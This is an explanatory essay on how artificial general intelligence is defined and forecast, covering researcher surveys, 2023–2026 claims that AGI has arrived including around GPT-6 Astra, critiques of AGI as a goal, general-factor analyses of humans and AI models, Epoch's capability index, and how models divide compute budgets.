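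The questions differed in their assumptions as well as their definitions. Only people asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. If researchers thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a disruption that would permanently prevent full automation, the median would move to the year by which they expected a 56 per cent chance without disruption, since 0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5. That would make the median later, but probably not by 69 years.

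Respondents who were asked about full automation first considered particular occupations, including lorry driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficult jobs that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. That would be a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is presented rather than by its content.

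The survey asked each question in two ways, which produced a second framing effect. Some people were asked for the year by which an event would reach a stated probability, and others for its probability within a stated number of years. People asked for probabilities tended to give answers that implied later dates. AI Impacts combined both kinds of answer, so its medians depend partly on the proportion of each.

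Taken literally, the two medians cannot both describe what researchers collectively believe. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, and the survey cannot show which date is closer to the researchers' considered view. The date for full automation was also 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey, which suggests that few respondents had a firm estimate. A single date from either question is therefore weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, though the shift to earlier dates on both questions shows that researchers had come to expect faster progress.

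### What the conditions change

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates are also easy to misread. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median date of 2050 assumes that this happens, so quoting it without the condition would overstate the experts' confidence. Multiplying 80 per cent by 50 per cent gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so the year by which AGI is more likely than not must be later. The figure is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

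## Claims that AGI has been reached, and whether it is a useful goal

Since 2023, some researchers and company leaders have said that AGI already exists, but few of them have named a test that others could apply.

### Claims from 2023 to early 2026

In 2023, Microsoft researchers declared that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, as Scientific American recounts. Their paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, used a 1994 statement signed by 52 psychologists, which defines intelligence as a general ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, grasp complex ideas and learn from experience. The researchers added that these abilities should be at or above the human level. Their evidence was a long series of examples in mathematics, programming, law and medicine, including a unicorn that the model drew by writing code. They claimed only an early and incomplete form of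 AGI, and the weaknesses they listed included long-term memory and planning, the second of which is part of their own definition. Aguilera Briones (2026) observes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that critics largely agreed about what the model had done but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, went further in an essay later that year, saying that AGI had arrived. Their evidence was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system which masters it gains a much broader capacity. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some patients who lose it through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division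 between language and reasoning. His standard requires only breadth, so a model could meet it despite making many elementary mistakes.

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Its title calls the evidence "clear". (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen of the Turing-test experiments.) The four compare AI with an individual person, so a system need not be perfect, know every subject or think as people do. Their evidence includes success in the Turing test and in mathematics competitions.

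Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that language alone is not enough for intelligence, and cite the coffee test as a reminder that people adapt to unfamiliar places. This objection succeeds only if AGI includes physical skills. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is a bigger problem for the *Nature* comment, because almost anyone can learn a new job over several months.

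Aguilera Briones tested a general form of the argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, checking it against different definitions of AGI. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human-style ability profiles, efficient learning or a scale of AGI levels did not. The claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. One person chose and scored all the definitions. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so some verdicts may already be out of date. For example, GPT-6 Astra's efficiency on the ARC-AGI-3 games would now strengthen the case under a definition based on learning.

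In March 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made his first claim that AGI had been achieved, speaking to the podcaster Lex Fridman. R&D World reports that his working definition was an AI agent that creates an app worth a billion dollars, which goes viral briefly and then "kind of dies away". An agent could meet this definition with a single lucrative success and no breadth of ability. If a million agents each launched an app with a one-in-a-million chance of such a hit, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 per cent, however poor they were at everything else. Huang himself put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

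### Astra and the "AGI era"

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. He expected AGI within a couple of years, still uneven but able to handle almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. At the launch of Astra on 3 September, he told reporters that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

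Brockman gave no definition of AGI. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* quotes him calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was no more exact in Thompson (2026), *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. A Chinese summary of that interview, 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, quotes him as saying that Astra, the model before it or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. This claim is very hard to prove wrong because it covers three models and doesn't state the threshold.

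Others at OpenAI were more cautious. The launch page does not call Astra AGI. According to Information Age, chief executive Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour" and made clear that the company still had some way to go.

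Brockman's main evidence was Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and its ability to use a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets faster than a person. The computer skills are more relevant to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by paid work. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks that involve several steps and programs, Astra scored 41.4 per cent, more than double the 18.1 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is rapid progress, but the score is still below half. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* asks why OpenAI omitted GDPval, its own test of professional work, from the launch, though it accepts that the omission does not disprove AGI.

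On 6 September Huang posted that "AGI has arrived". Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that he cited four years of rapid progress at OpenAI and the more than 100,000 Nvidia systems used to train Astra, and said that another 400,000 Nvidia processors would come online. The number of chips used to train a model doesn't measure what it can do. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* notes that the post also advertised Nvidia, and that Huang had recently called the term effectively meaningless.

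Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, which thinks AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent", accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He had helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but then judged Astra by the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. Marcus may have picked the harder of his two standards, but he had agreed to those tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition appeared, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra.

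Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra could do every trivial thing that an eight-year-old can. One such failure would refute the claim that Astra matches all human abilities, but not the claim that it meets the charter's definition, which requires only most paid work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason shows only that the claim is unproven, since without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra is not AGI either. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He counts this against AGI, but under a definition based on jobs, matching an expert at greater speed would be strong evidence for it, because an employer would gladly pay for the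 same work done sooner.

Some critics doubted the figures themselves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI changed several results after the launch, including Astra's rate of invented facts, which went from 4.2 to 2.0 per cent and back. An early draft for journalists also gave its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, not 99.9. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, blamed "benchmaxxing", in which a company reruns a test with slightly different settings and reports the best result. The two ARC scores are only a mild example of this, because ARC Prize obtained both, at different levels of reasoning effort, and they differ by only 1.3 points. Live Science also reports that Astra scored 61 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, no higher than Sol. That score is poor evidence for a new era, though it doesn't contradict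 Astra's large gains in using computers.

Brockman and Huang both gain if investors and customers believe that AGI is here. Aguilera Briones argues that such an interest makes people poor judges of their own claims, though it does not make the claims false. OpenAI had also once had a contractual motive, but by the time Brockman made his claim, the April agreement with Microsoft had ended the link between OpenAI's payments and AGI. Brockman told reporters there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". His claim therefore did not affect those payments, and no panel was required to check it.

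### Astra's record on the proposed tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers had proposed. It found good evidence on several aspects of general intelligence, but no direct evaluation of Astra on others. The table combines its findings with other reports from the time.

| Proposed test | Astra's record in September 2026 |
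|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Near-perfect with one harness, well short of it with the standard one |
| Turing's imitation game | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Lovelace test: create something that the system's designers cannot account for | Evidence from earlier GPT models only |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | No ruling by the panel; Marcus thought it might manage one or two |
| GDPval | No score in OpenAI's launch materials; Artificial Analysis ranked it below Sol on its own version |
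| Coffee test | Not possible without a robot |

Marcus's estimate comes from Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada de la AGI*. The table contains one fairly clear success but no complete set of results for a broad range of abilities. OpenAI's other scores, such as 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, do not make up for this because nobody has said what score an AGI would need on those tests.

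The AGI Society also points out that, according to OpenAI, an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra put it into checkable form. If the proof holds, it shows what OpenAI can build, but Astra can be credited only with making it checkable.

Combining the achievements of several models would make AGI far too easy to claim. A company with a chess program, a translation program and a program that reads X-rays does not have one system that can do all three, still less one that can learn a fourth skill. The Marcus–Brundage bet excludes a set of ten separate systems for this reason. Astra also should not be credited with passing the imitation game just because earlier OpenAI models did. New models do not always keep their predecessors' abilities, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than Sol in customer support, scientific programming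 and reasoning over long documents.

### The case against AGI as a goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that having AGI as a goal harms research. The shared term makes people believe they agree about what they are building. Its loose definition encourages poor science, because researchers cannot say what result would count against their claims. And the promise of a machine that can do everything lets developers put off deciding what it is for and who should benefit. The paper recommends setting more goals, making them more specific, and having a wider group of people choose them.

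Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more practical objection in their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*. They argue that AGI has no moment as obvious as the first successful atomic bomb test, because no level of ability would transform the economy by itself. In their view, an announcement that AGI has arrived therefore wouldn't help businesses and governments decide what to do next.

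The launch of Astra supports them. OpenAI classed the model as "critical" for cybersecurity, which under its rules means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. OpenAI therefore slowed the release for more safety tests and gave only a small group of testers access to the strongest cyber functions. These restrictions followed from a threshold for one stated ability, while Axios and the other reports describe no consequences of Brockman's welcome to the AGI era.

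Defenders of the goal can accept that AGI has no exact threshold. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares working towards it with driving from Paris to the Alps. The driver doesn't need to know where the mountains begin, as long as the road leads towards them. This is a good answer to the charge that a vague goal is meaningless, and it fits how Goertzel and others used the term when nearly all AI was narrow. It works less well when systems have uneven abilities. If a new model is better at using computers but worse at long documents, people who value those skills differently will disagree about whether it is closer to AGI. The comparison also doesn't help settle whether AGI has been reached, which matters for anyone who claims it has and for contracts that depend on it.

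### Whether people are general

A deeper objection is that "general intelligence" describes nothing that exists, even in people. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, has argued this for some time. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that the human brain is extremely general, because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything a computer can compute. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

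Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither universal nor general. With limited time and memory, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Evolution fitted them for survival in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary modern program. On this view, people think they are general because they cannot see what they are unable to do.

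There are 2^(2^n) possible rules that take the answers to n yes-or-no questions and return a yes or a no. That is about 4.3 billion rules for five questions and a number with 309 digits for ten. No person could learn most of the rules for ten questions, since there are far more of them than atoms in the observable universe.

But nearly all of these rules are lists with no pattern, which nobody has any reason to learn. Counting them equally makes the same assumption as the no-free-lunch theorems, and it makes every possible mind look equally narrow. Hassabis's standard, in contrast, is too broad. Someone with unlimited paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand, but a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could run the same programs, and nobody would call that machine generally intelligent.

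The useful meaning of "general" lies between these two. A general hospital treats many illnesses but not all of them, and a person can likewise learn to cook, nurse or keep accounts. Human breadth is therefore a meaningful standard for a machine if testers specify which people and which tasks they mean. It is also a practical standard, because employers have designed most jobs for people. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss it as inconsistent and insist that the words used to name a field's goal matter. They have a fair point about the name, but a definition that states its human baseline can be clear even though "general" is an imperfect label for it.

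### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, so it does not have to start out good at everything. This is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but without the name "general" or his emphasis on comparison with people.

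They argue that such systems will have to specialise. In nature, a species that can live in many habitats is seldom the best adapted to any of them. In machine learning, training a model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. Tasks with a common structure can also help one another, however. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded by concentrating on a single problem. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI that predicts protein shapes should not also do household chores. Marcus calls AlphaFold 3 his favourite example of AI, and told a London audience that "maybe we don't need AGI right now".

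AlphaFold is strong evidence that a specialised system can be extremely valuable, but weaker evidence that a general one is unachievable. Goldfeder and colleagues reason that if a machine has limited energy and infinitely many tasks, the energy available for each task approaches zero. This holds only if nothing learnt for one task is useful in another. A model that learns to read English can use that skill in law, medicine and history without relearning it for each.

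Another part of their case concerns language models, which write text one piece at a time. If each piece has a chance e of being wrong and no error can be repaired, the chance that n pieces are all correct is (1 − e)^n. If e is 1 per cent, this chance is 37 per cent for 100 pieces and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. But agents often can repair their errors, for instance by running a program and reading the error message. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.5 falls much more slowly than this formula predicts. If human working time stands in for the number of steps, a constant error rate and a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply 10 per cent success on 16-hour tasks, but METR's curve gives 33 per cent. Part of that difference may arise because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, but the formula alone does not show that long tasks are beyond language models.

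As a goal, SAI has several of the faults that its proposers find in AGI. They leave "utility" undefined, so SAI is no clearer than OpenAI's charter about which tasks matter. Speed of learning also depends on which skills a tester picks and whether the tester counts hours, examples or computing power. The definition is also extremely demanding, because a single system that could learn to beat people at any human task would satisfy almost every definition of AGI once it had done so. If a group of specialists is allowed to meet the definition together, it would still need a coordinator with considerable breadth to understand each request, choose the right specialist and combine the results.

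Brockman, by contrast, concludes that limited resources favour general systems. OpenAI pulled back from its video generator Sora partly because Sora needed a separate line of development, and he says that two such lines are "very hard to sustain" when computing power is short. A specialist may be better at its task and cheaper to run, while a general model spreads the cost of its training over many uses. Which approach makes better use of limited resources depends on how much of what a system learns in one field carries over to others.

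## Whether cognitive capacity is one resource that can be moved between domains

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised systems by assuming that a machine must divide limited resources among its tasks, as a household divides its money between rent and food. Money is fungible, meaning it can be used for one purpose as well as another. Anyone who thinks of cognitive capacity this way assumes that different abilities have a common cause, that this cause is a limited quantity, and that its owner can redirect it at will.

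Performance in two domains can have a common cause that is not a limited quantity. Good teaching may help a school's pupils do well in both history and physics, but a pupil cannot take it out of history and use it for physics. Even a limited quantity may be impossible to redirect. Someone who spent 1,000 hours learning French cannot move those hours to Chinese.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor, now called g, to explain why scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. This factor sits at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes g as the single number that best compresses a person's results on many correlated tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), g typically accounts for 40 to 60 per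 cent of the variance in human scores. With ten tests, the figure would be 100 per cent if the tests were perfectly correlated and 10 per cent if they were completely unrelated. Psychologists who independently build different sets of tests arrive at almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95.

Spearman thought that g might be a kind of "mental energy" that powers many separate mental engines, which would make g a resource. But at least three other theories explain the same correlations without such energy.

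Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary of Spearman, proposed that the mind contains a large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and that every test uses many of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, each varying independently across people, and each test uses 600 of them chosen at random. Any two tests will then share about 360 bonds, which is 60 per cent of what each one uses, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6. Factor analysis would produce a strong general factor even though the model contains no general ability.

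According to mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary follows arithmetic lessons more easily, for example, and practice in arithmetic may help with reasoning. The abilities correlate by adulthood because they developed together. According to process overlap theory, most tests need a few of the same processes, such as keeping information in mind while ignoring distractions. A person who is weak in one of these processes does badly on many tests, however good their more specialised abilities are.

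Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes it. Thomson's theory, mutualism and process overlap are consistent with psychometric g in some form, but not with psychological g. Test scores alone do not settle whether psychological g exists, because all the theories were designed to produce the same correlations.

Even proof of a common cause would not show that the cause is a shared resource. A shared resource implies a trade-off within one person, but a general factor only describes differences between people. Suppose Anna has 100 units of mental energy and Ben has 60, and each divides them equally between two tasks. Anna does better on both, so the scores correlate positively across people, even though she would do worse on one task if she gave more energy to the other. The scores would correlate in the same way if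 Anna simply had a faster brain and faced no trade-off. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers have to test the same person on two tasks at once.

### Attention as a resource

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman set out the best-known single-resource theory in his 1973 book *Attention and Effort*. He described attention as a limited pool of mental effort that people divide among their activities. The size of the pool varies somewhat with alertness, but a demanding task leaves less for everything else. This explains why a driver stops talking while overtaking a lorry on a narrow road.

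How well people can do two tasks at once depends on the kind of task as well as its difficulty, which a single pool of capacity does not easily explain. Most people can follow a spoken story while they draw, but not while they read a different story, even if drawing and reading take equal effort. Christopher Wickens therefore proposed several pools, separating sight from hearing, verbal from spatial material, and perceiving and thinking from responding. Two tasks interfere most when they need the same pools. A driver can take spoken directions more safely than directions on a screen, because watching the road already uses sight. On Wickens's account, a person can move capacity only between tasks that draw on the same pool.

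In 1984, David Navon questioned the idea of mental resources, comparing them to the stone in the folk tale about stone soup, in which a traveller claims to make soup from a stone and persuades the villagers to add everything that gives it flavour. Two tasks can interfere even when no resource is scarce, because the output of one can disrupt the other. Someone who counts coins while another person reads out random numbers will probably lose count because the numbers are confusing, not because a supply of mental energy has run out. Navon also saw that theorists can protect a resource theory from any result by adding another resource whenever two tasks don't interfere.

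This criticism applies less to Wickens's theory, which specifies its pools in advance and so predicts which pairs of tasks will interfere. Designers of cockpits and car dashboards can use those predictions whether or not the pools correspond to anything in the brain. The experiments show that people have limits and can shift effort between some tasks, but they do not support the idea of a single pool that serves every purpose equally well.

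### The general factor in AI models

Researchers apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. In *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Maimon and colleagues stress that this analogy is mathematical rather than cognitive. A general factor in models need not have the same cause as the one in people.

The first large studies covered models that are now several generations old. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and others analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. The largest, comprehension, accounted for 33 per cent of the tasks' shared variance. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found one general factor that explained 66 per cent of the variance across 591 models. They did not call this factor artificial general intelligence, because they expected true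 AGI to appear in spatial as well as verbal tests. They thought "achievement" might describe it better, since the models had perhaps learnt a great deal without being good at solving new problems.

More recent studies also find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, and Zhu's data include GDPval and other tests of paid work. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found one large factor and up to two small ones that stood out from random data. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the scores behind Epoch's own index. The table compares the studies, with a dash where a figure is not available.

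| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and others, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors, the largest with 33% of shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2023 | 591 | 12 | One factor with 66% |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025 | 60 | 44 | Eight factors |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | – | Up to 39 | First component with about half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
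| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, 2026 | – | – | First factor with almost 70% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 | 12 | First component with 79% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable. With five unrelated tests, the first component would still cover at least 20 per cent of the variance, but with twelve it might cover only about 8. The number of factors also depends on the rule researchers use to decide which to keep. Zhu gives this as a reason why Burnell found three factors and *From Benchmarks to Skills* found eight.

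The general factor usually looks stronger in models than in people, partly because of which models are compared. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones are good at everything. Similarly, across twenty years of mobile phones, the quality of the camera, screen and processor would correlate almost perfectly, although different engineers improved each of them. The correlation would be much weaker among phones from a single year.

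Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. When he adjusted every score for date, the factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Size had a similar effect among older models. Zhu reports that when Ryan Kearns, in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), adjusted their scores for the improvement that size would predict, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation remained in both cases, so neither date nor size explains all of it.

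The factor may also be weakening. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. This drop would be expected if developers had begun to improve different abilities separately. However, the later group contained only four models, so one unusual model could have caused it.

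A model's average score on existing benchmarks still predicts its score on a new one quite well, at least if the new benchmark resembles them. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the others. For the four tests of paid or practical work, a plain average of the remaining benchmarks explained 77 per cent of the variance, while three separate factors explained 81 per cent. This improvement was small but fairly reliable with the linear methods that predicted best, and it disappeared with methods based on decision trees.

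### Epoch's index and its second dimension

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, turns these correlations into a single score for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, needed such a scale because benchmarks quickly become too easy and few models take all of them. Epoch estimates a model's ability and the difficulty of each benchmark together, from whatever scores exist. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at the core of the method:

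Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50 per cent. If α were 0.1 and a benchmark had difficulty 150, a model with capability 140 would score about 27 per cent and one with capability 160 about 73 per cent. A model can thus get a capability score without taking every test, and good results on hard benchmarks are more informative about a strong model than good results on easy ones.

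Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that the index has no maximum and that Epoch fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A difference of 20 points is therefore the gap between those two models, not 20 units of some independent quantity. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The index can rank models, but it cannot show that one is a tenth more intelligent than another.

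The formula has only one C for each model, so the index rests on the assumption that a single dimension is enough, which is reasonable as an approximation. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that a wide range of release dates pushes these figures up. Specialised systems fit the scale badly, since they can get a low ECI despite being excellent in their own field. The choice of tests can also affect close comparisons. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that in late 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the ECI but was three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

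Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does better on mathematics than on the other tests. The separate indices cannot show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because the method scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index.

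Epoch looked for a second dimension in its data and found one of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers and carrying out long tasks, but relatively poor at understanding video and at the hardest mathematics. Epoch called the dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

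Epoch AI uses this result to compare two explanations of the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. But developers may have deliberately given up some mathematical ability to improve coding, which would suggest that capacity is a limited resource.

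### Compute as the unit of intelligence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed a simpler measure in 2023. He suggested that compute is the local unit of intelligence for language models, much as the local currency is the unit of wealth. The unit is local because Barak was comparing only models with the same general architecture and well-chosen training methods, not models with elephants or people. He drew an analogy with the genus *Homo*, in which species with larger brains were, roughly speaking, more intelligent.

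The claim fits the history of language models, whose makers used more compute for each generation and got better results on most tests. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a model's general score correlated at about 0.6 with its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and larger models usually take more compute to train. But compute is only a proxy, because better training data or a better method lets a developer get more out of the same amount. Zhu found that adjusting for both training compute and release date weakened the general factor no more than adjusting for release date alone. However, he had compute figures for only 58 models, and newer models also tend to use more compute, so the effects of compute and release date are hard to separate.

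Even if Barak is right, training compute is limited, and nobody can redirect it once it has been used. Training adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time, and they usually stay fixed after it ends. The developer cannot take back the compute used to teach the model French and use it for chemistry. It can train the model further, but has to pay for new compute and find suitable data. The person who spent 1,000 hours on French cannot reuse those hours either, but the developer can copy the trained model to as many machines as it can afford.

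Compute used while answering can be moved between domains much more easily. A reasoning model can write one line of working on an easy question and twenty pages on a hard one. Its owner can use the same chips for a contract in the morning and a proof in the afternoon, switching between them immediately, within the limits of what the model has learnt.

People also have to divide a fixed capacity among tasks in a way that machines do not. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces much of human thought to each person having one brain with a fixed capacity, a limited lifetime, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. People break problems into smaller goals because they cannot search all the way to a solution. For example, the fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube work in memorised stages and use about 50 moves, while a computer with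 a huge table of answers never needs more than 20. A machine's owner can buy more compute, run many copies and transfer what one copy learns to the others, so the machine's capacity depends on how much the owner chooses to spend.

### Dividing a budget

An invented example shows what it means to divide compute well. A model has 100 units to split between two tasks. With c units, its chance of success is 1 − exp(−c/20) on the easier task and 1 − exp(−c/80) on the harder one. Both chances rise quickly at first and then level off, but the harder task needs four times as much compute to reach the same chance.

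The best division is the one at which an extra unit would add equally to both tasks. If it would add more to one of them, the model should move a unit there. For c units on the easier task, this condition is:

(1/20) × exp(−c/20) = (1/80) × exp(−(100 − c)/80)

Taking logarithms gives c = 16 × (ln 4 + 1.25), or about 42. The other 58 units go to the harder task.

| Units on easier and harder task | Chance on easier task | Chance on harder task | Expected successes |
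|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 99% | 0% | 0.99 |
| 50 and 50 | 92% | 46% | 1.38 |
| 42 and 58 | 88% | 52% | 1.39 |
| 0 and 100 | 0% | 71% | 0.71 |

With this budget, an equal split is almost as good as the best one, but the split matters more when the budget is smaller. A model with only 20 units does best by putting all of them into the easier task, which gives it a 63 per cent chance of success, or 0.63 expected successes. An equal split would give it a 39 per cent chance on the easier task and a 12 per cent chance on the harder one, or 0.51 expected successes in total.

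Now suppose there is a third task, to state a password that the model has never seen and cannot guess or look up. The model's chance of success is zero however much compute it uses, so the best division is still 42 and 58, with nothing for the password. Dividing the 100 units equally among the three tasks would reduce the expected number of successes from 1.39 to 1.15. The model lacks a piece of information that more compute cannot provide. A calculation that treats every task as needing more or less of one resource does not account for such tasks, but they are common in ordinary work. A system may lack a customer's preferences, a permission, a tool, or a skill that its training never covered.

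### How models divide a shared budget

Most benchmarks give a model a fresh budget for every question, so it never has to divide one budget between questions. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time and one budget for all six. Each set contained three easy problems, two medium and one hard, in random order and without labels. There were 50 sets each in mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. In one version, the model had no tools, and the budget limited how many tokens (pieces of text) it could write. In the other, it could run programs, and the budget limited how many actions it could take.

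Models differ greatly in how much they normally write, so Wang and colleagues measured how much each model used without a limit and set its budget at either 20 or 80 per cent of that amount. They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times each, to measure how often the model solved it at each level.

From these separate runs, they calculated in hindsight the best possible division of the shared budget. The main results cover six models in 72 combinations of subject, budget and version. In 71 of them, the model would have solved more problems with the best division than it actually did, and in the other it would have solved the same number. The table gives a few examples, with the average number of problems solved out of six.

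| Model and test | Budget | Solved by the model | Best division in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max, mathematics, no tools | 20% | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, programming, no tools | 20% | 1.38 | 3.12 |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning, no tools | 20% | 0.34 | 1.94 |
| GPT-5.5, abstract reasoning, with tools | 80% | 4.72 | 5.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, mathematics, with tools | 20% | 4.46 | 4.46 |

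The gap is partly an artefact, because no real planner knows beforehand how much each problem will need. The hindsight calculation also benefits from lucky successes, since there were only five runs per level. A fairer comparison is with a rule that gives every problem a sixth of the budget. Without tools and with the larger budget, this rule beat three or four of the six models (the paper gives both figures). But this comparison also favours the rule, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded success fit within that share, even if the model usually failed.

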